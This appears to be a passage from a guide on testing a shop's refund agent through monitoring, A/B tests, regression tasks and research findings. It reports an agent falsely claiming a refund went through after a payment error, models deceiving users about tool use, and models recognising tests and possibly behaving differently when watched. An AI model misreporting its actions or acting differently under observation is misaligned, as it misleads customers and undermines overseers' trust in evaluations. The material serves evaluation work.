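Releasing the agent to 5% of customers is also a test, but the shop no longer knows the right answers in advance. For Maria Lind's refund, the developers worked out the correct final state of the database before the trial began. Nobody has done that for a real customer's request, so the shop needs other ways to check whether the agent handled it properly.

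### What live methods detect and miss

Anthropic recommends combining automated tests with methods that use real traffic, because a failure that gets past one may be caught by another.

| Method | What it can detect | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monitoring live transcripts | Tool errors and broken rules in real conversations | Mistakes that need a known right answer to spot |
| Running a new version on copied traffic | Bad replies to real requests, before any customer gets them | How the customer would have answered, and what the agent's actions would have caused |
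| Limited release | Faults that appear only with real customers and real systems | Rare failures |
| A/B test | Differences in customer outcomes between two versions | The reasons for them, and errors that customers don't notice |
| User feedback | Problems that nobody thought to test for | Most failures, because few customers write in |

Monitoring can rely on rules that hold for every refund. A program can check that each refund the agent announces has a matching row in the table, that no row exceeds $100, and that the customer passed an identity check first. It can't verify the customer's claim that the kettle arrived cracked.

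In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested an unreleased OpenAI model on copied traffic. They took real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message and had the model write the next reply. They generated only one reply per conversation. Continuing would require a simulated user, since the real user's next message responded to the original reply.

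Tools make this harder, because an unreleased agent that can act on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to prevent. For coding agents, Williams and colleagues had a second model simulate the tools' responses, then asked a third model to pick the real run from pairs of real and simulated runs. At first, the third model picked the simulated run only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about the same as guessing, when the tool simulator had the original transcript, a copy of the code from that time, past tool responses and read-only network access. The shop could use its dummy payment service in the same way.

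A limited release uses the real tools but may be too small to reveal rare faults. Suppose the shop has 20,000 refund conversations a week and gives the new version 5% of them, or 1,000. If the new version pays the wrong person in one of every 500 conversations on average, there is still a 14% chance that no wrong payment will occur in the first week.

An A/B test assigns customers to the two versions at random, so the groups differ only by chance. If 5% of customers got the new version, the shop would need about three weeks to detect a rise from 80% to 82% in satisfied customers, or 30 weeks if only one customer in ten answered the survey. An even split would cut these times to four days and six weeks, but half of the customers would get a version that might be worse.

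Satisfaction is also an imperfect measure of success. An impostor who receives someone else's refund will probably rate the agent highly. Gupta, Lima Pacheco and colleagues (2026), in *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale*, point out that a company can raise satisfaction with its agent by passing difficult cases and frustrated customers to staff. They therefore also track the share of requests resolved without staff. That share can mislead too, because a transfer is sometimes the right outcome. For this reason, *CARE* (2026), which describes a customer-service agent in production, treats satisfaction as the main live measure and transfers to staff as a secondary one.

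### From a complaint to a regression test

Suppose a customer complains that the agent told them ten days ago that it had issued a $38 refund, but the money never arrived. The shop's records show that version 42 handled the conversation. In the transcript, `process_refund` returned "card expired", and the agent then wrote "your refund has been issued".

The developers first search the past month for other conversations in which the agent announced a refund but the table has no matching row. They find 12, and only one of those customers had complained. They then turn the failure into a test:

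1. They copy the order and the relevant account details into the test database, replacing anything that could identify the customer.
2. They set the dummy payment service to return the same error, and write a script for a simulated customer who wants the money back on the card.
3. The support manager decides what the agent should have done, which is to explain the problem and transfer the customer to staff.
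4. They write a grader that requires an empty refunds table, a call to `transfer_to_human` and no claim that the refund went through. They check it with a reference solution and with the original bad reply.
5. They run version 42 on the task 20 times, and it fails nine times.

The fifth step shows that the task reproduces the fault. If version 42 had passed every trial, the task might have lacked something needed to trigger the fault, such as an earlier part of the conversation.

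The developers change the agent harness so that it explicitly instructs the agent to tell the customer and call staff after a payment error. The new version passes all 20 trials. An agent that still failed 45% of the time would almost never pass all 20, so the change clearly helped. The developers add the task to the regression suite, which already includes Lind's ordinary refund. That refund task would catch an agent that had started transferring every customer to staff. After the release, the shop keeps running the search for announced refunds with no matching row.

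### Do better test scores lead to better live results?

Few published studies compare offline scores with live results for the same agents, and most of those don't measure whether the agent did its job.

The study closest to the shop's situation comes from Nubank, a bank with more than 100 million customers. Gupta and colleagues released ten successive versions of an agent that answers questions about undelivered bank cards, each to 1% of traffic at first. LLM judges had scored the versions offline for faults such as failing to check the delivery data. Versions with fewer faults generally had higher customer satisfaction, measured by a survey question about recommending the service. The two versions that improved most offline also had the largest gains in live use, while one that had barely improved offline gained almost nothing.

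Gupta and colleagues call the correlation strong but give no coefficient. They had used the same judges to screen out weak versions before release, so nobody knows whether customers would have disliked those versions too. The versions also differed greatly. The original agent could only search help articles and transfer customers to staff, whereas later versions could track a card and order a replacement.

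Their results for other agents show that an offline gain doesn't translate into a live gain at a fixed rate.

| Nubank agent | Change in faults found offline | Change in satisfaction score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Card delivery, best versions | 20 to 25 points fewer | +37 points |
| Debt management | 3.5 points fewer | +40 points |
| Credit limits | 11 and 15 points fewer on two measures | +4.5 points |

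Each agent had its own judges, so a point on one agent's scale is not equivalent to a point on another's. Nubank could use the scores to choose between versions of one agent, but not to predict how much more satisfied customers would be with a different agent.

Meta has data from many more experiments. In *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, Li, Nath and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the results of A/B tests on an assistant that uses tools. They ran each version on the same 4,832 cases taken from past conversations, and a classifier estimated how likely the user was to return within six hours. They then applied the method, without further changes, to 113 comparisons from eight later A/B tests, which measured users' engagement over seven days.

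The classifier's score alone predicted the wrong direction in 31 of the 113 comparisons, all between models from different capability tiers. A score that also accounted for tier never predicted the wrong direction. It predicted 75 changes, of which 58 matched a clear live change and 17 had no clear live effect. It missed ten changes.

Most of the improvement came from knowing which model was in the higher tier. In the 78 comparisons within a tier, which are more like a developer's everyday edits, the combined score detected 25 of the 33 clear changes and the classifier alone detected 23, a difference that could be chance. Meta's existing evaluators, a mix of model-based judges and rule-based checks, did worse on another set of comparisons. The best of the five detected about half of the changes, and fewer than half of its predictions were right. Engagement is a doubtful measure for a refund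 agent, since a customer whose refund went smoothly has no reason to come back that day.

In *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot*, Gong, Liggett and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft compared scores from five offline benchmarks with full A/B results for 20 candidate systems. These systems suggest edits while a programmer types and are not multi-step agents. No correlation between benchmark scores and A/B results was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. On one benchmark, candidates with higher scores tended to have more of their suggestions dismissed, perhaps because they made more suggestions. Each correlation used at most ten experiments, so some of the benchmarks may still be useful.

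The results for the final Copilot model also depended on the surrounding software. When Microsoft changed only the model, users dismissed 12% more suggestions than with the previous system. When it also changed the editor, they dismissed 10% fewer, although the decrease was not significant after correction. A score for the model alone could not have predicted both results.

Williams and colleagues predicted how often OpenAI's models would misbehave after release, for example by deceiving users about their use of tools. Across 60 predictions for three models, the predicted and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But many of these rates change little between releases, and for GPT-5.4 the predictions were no better overall than assuming that nothing would change. For the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed by at least half, however, the predictions were more accurate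 than that assumption in eight cases.

The worst forecast was of how often a model would use its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. The main cause was a mismatch between the test software and the production software. Without such mismatches, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21.

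*A/B Agent* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.67 between an LLM judge's scores and A/B test results, but the judge scored strategies that an agent had proposed for a product, not an agent's work with users.

Offline tests therefore seem better at detecting large differences than at ranking similar versions. The shop can learn how far to trust its own suite by recording how much each release changes both the offline score and live performance. It should also occasionally send a small, closely monitored share of traffic to a harmless version that scored poorly, since otherwise it can't learn whether the suite rejects good versions.

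### When a suite becomes too easy

Even a suite that once predicted live results well stops distinguishing between agents when they pass nearly every task. Suppose the shop's agent passes 48 of 50 tasks. A perfect new version would pass only two more, too few for a significant gain on McNemar's test. Anthropic calls this *saturation*, and notes that large gains in ability then appear as small increases in the score. A saturated suite can still detect when a new version performs worse.

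Terminal-Bench published results for the same models on an older version of its benchmark and on the harder version 3.0.

| Model | Version 2.1 | Version 3.0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.8% | 33.8% |
| Grok 4.5 | 79.3% | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.9% | 21.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 78.4% | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 75.7% | 14.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 74.6% | 14.6% |

Fable 5 was 4.9 points ahead of Opus 4.8 on version 2.1 and 12.7 points ahead on version 3.0. The range across all six models grew from 9 points to almost 20. Grok 4.5 fell from second place to fourth, but it had led Opus 4.8 by only 0.4 points on version 2.1.

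Difficulty may not be the only reason. Version 3.0 also covers more kinds of work, and Fable 5 may be especially good at the new ones. The new version has only 74 tasks, so a gap of 12.7 points amounts to about nine tasks.

As agents improve, it takes more work to write tasks that they fail for the right reasons. Version 3.0 needed more than 100 contributors and reviewers. Experts in each field checked whether the instructions matched the graders. The team also tested every task with strong agents, the reference solution and an agent that tried to cheat.

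A suite can also become uninformative because it tests the wrong kind of work. Anthropic gives the example of Qodo, a code-review company that was at first unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5. Qodo's tests gave the model one attempt at short coding problems, so they missed its gains on longer tasks. The shop's best source of harder tasks is its own live traffic, especially requests that the agent handed to staff but might have handled itself.

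### Can agents write the tests?

A coding agent can write a test suite in minutes, but the tests may not work. In *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation*, Zhou, Woo and colleagues (2026) gave AI systems the source code of 20 agents and, in most cases, transcripts of those agents' runs. The systems had to decide what to measure and write a program to measure it. Each system received two requests per agent, one as vague as "evaluate this agent" and one specific, for a total of 40 attempts.

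The main metric, Eval@1, is the share of attempts in which the program runs without errors and produces meaningful results the first time. A program fails if it gives every run the same score, uses made-up data in place of the agent's real output, or treats the agent's own answers as the correct ones. The table shows the results with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| System | Eval@1 |
| --- | --- |
| Single prompt, no tools | 17.5% |
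| Coding assistant with source code only | 60% |
| Coding assistant with source code and transcripts | 35% |
| The same, but writing a plan first | 30% |
| The same, with a plan and evaluation skills (EvalAgent) | 65% |

The *evaluation skills* are written procedures, code templates and a way to look up current software documentation. Removing them cut Eval@1 from 65% to 30%. Much of the benefit seems to come from the documentation lookup, because EvalAgent reached only 20% without it. The skills made little difference when the assistant had to write one metric, but a large difference when it had to write five.

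The 60% for source code alone is inflated, because some of those programs ran on placeholder code instead of the agent's real behaviour. EvalAgent's 65% could rise to an estimated 87.5% with a three-line fix, because nine of its 14 failures were caused by the same missing function.

Eval@1 doesn't measure whether a grading program's verdicts are right. One assistant's program graded travel plans by searching for 30 verbs, so "the museum was closed" scored the same as a detailed plan for a visit. A program that passed every refund conversation containing "has been issued" would run on real transcripts and give different scores to different runs, so it could also satisfy Eval@1. Yet it would pass the agent that announced a refund after the card had expired.

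Three experts compared EvalAgent's work with that of the assistant that planned first, considering whether the metrics were relevant, the code was sound and the program followed its plan. They preferred EvalAgent's work in 79.5% of their judgments. Zhou, Woo and colleagues had no correct verdicts to check the programs' verdicts against, so the study doesn't report how many failed runs the programs would pass or how many good runs they would fail.

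An agent can still reduce the shop's work by drafting tasks and graders from complaints. The developers should then run control submissions through each grader, and the support manager should approve the rule for success. *One-Eval* (Shen, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gives people a similar role in a simpler task, choosing and setting up existing benchmarks for language models. A person can edit or reject the system's plan before anything runs.

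### Models that recognise a test

A test score may also fail to predict performance in real use because the model can tell that it is being tested. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. Given one transcript of each kind, the models would rate the test as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time (guessing would give 50%). Within each company's family of models, the newest was best at telling them apart. The real conversations came mostly from public collections, so the models might do better or worse on a particular company's traffic.

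Williams and colleagues found a sharper contrast using OpenAI's own data. GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of the transcripts in every group of conventional tests, which included SWE-bench and a private coding benchmark. The model often relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called `solution.py`.

A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about being tested while it works. Developers usually measure whether it does by searching its written reasoning for statements that it is being tested. In Williams and colleagues' alignment tests, which check for behaviour such as deception, GPT-5.2 made such statements in 1.2% to 26.8% of runs, depending on the group of tests, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. The researchers detected no such statements in the tests of ordinary ability.

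*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) makes a similar comparison for the language model Beam. Beam mentioned being tested about as often in the safety tests as in real use, except in a test of attempts to get around its safety rules. Its developers add that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

The effect on behaviour is less clear. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which researchers added such statements to a model's reasoning or removed them. In a 2025 experiment, this changed how often models acted covertly, but in a 2026 experiment on models with downloadable weights, it had at most a small effect on their answers.

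None of these measurements shows whether an agent completes more refunds in a test than in real use. Most concern safety, where a model might behave better because it expects to be watched. A model might also take less care in a test because it expects no real consequences. For ordinary tasks, unrealistic customers and unusually reliable tools may distort the score more than the model's recognition that it is being tested, but no study here separates these effects.

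The shop can remove obvious clues, such as a customer called "Test User" or an order numbered 12345. It can also recreate requests that the live agent has already handled in the test environment, and compare how often the same version skips the identity check live and in the test. A difference could mean that the model had recognised the test, but the dummy tools or the simulated customer could also be responsible. Whatever the cause, the developers would know that the test had understated or overstated a risk to real customers.
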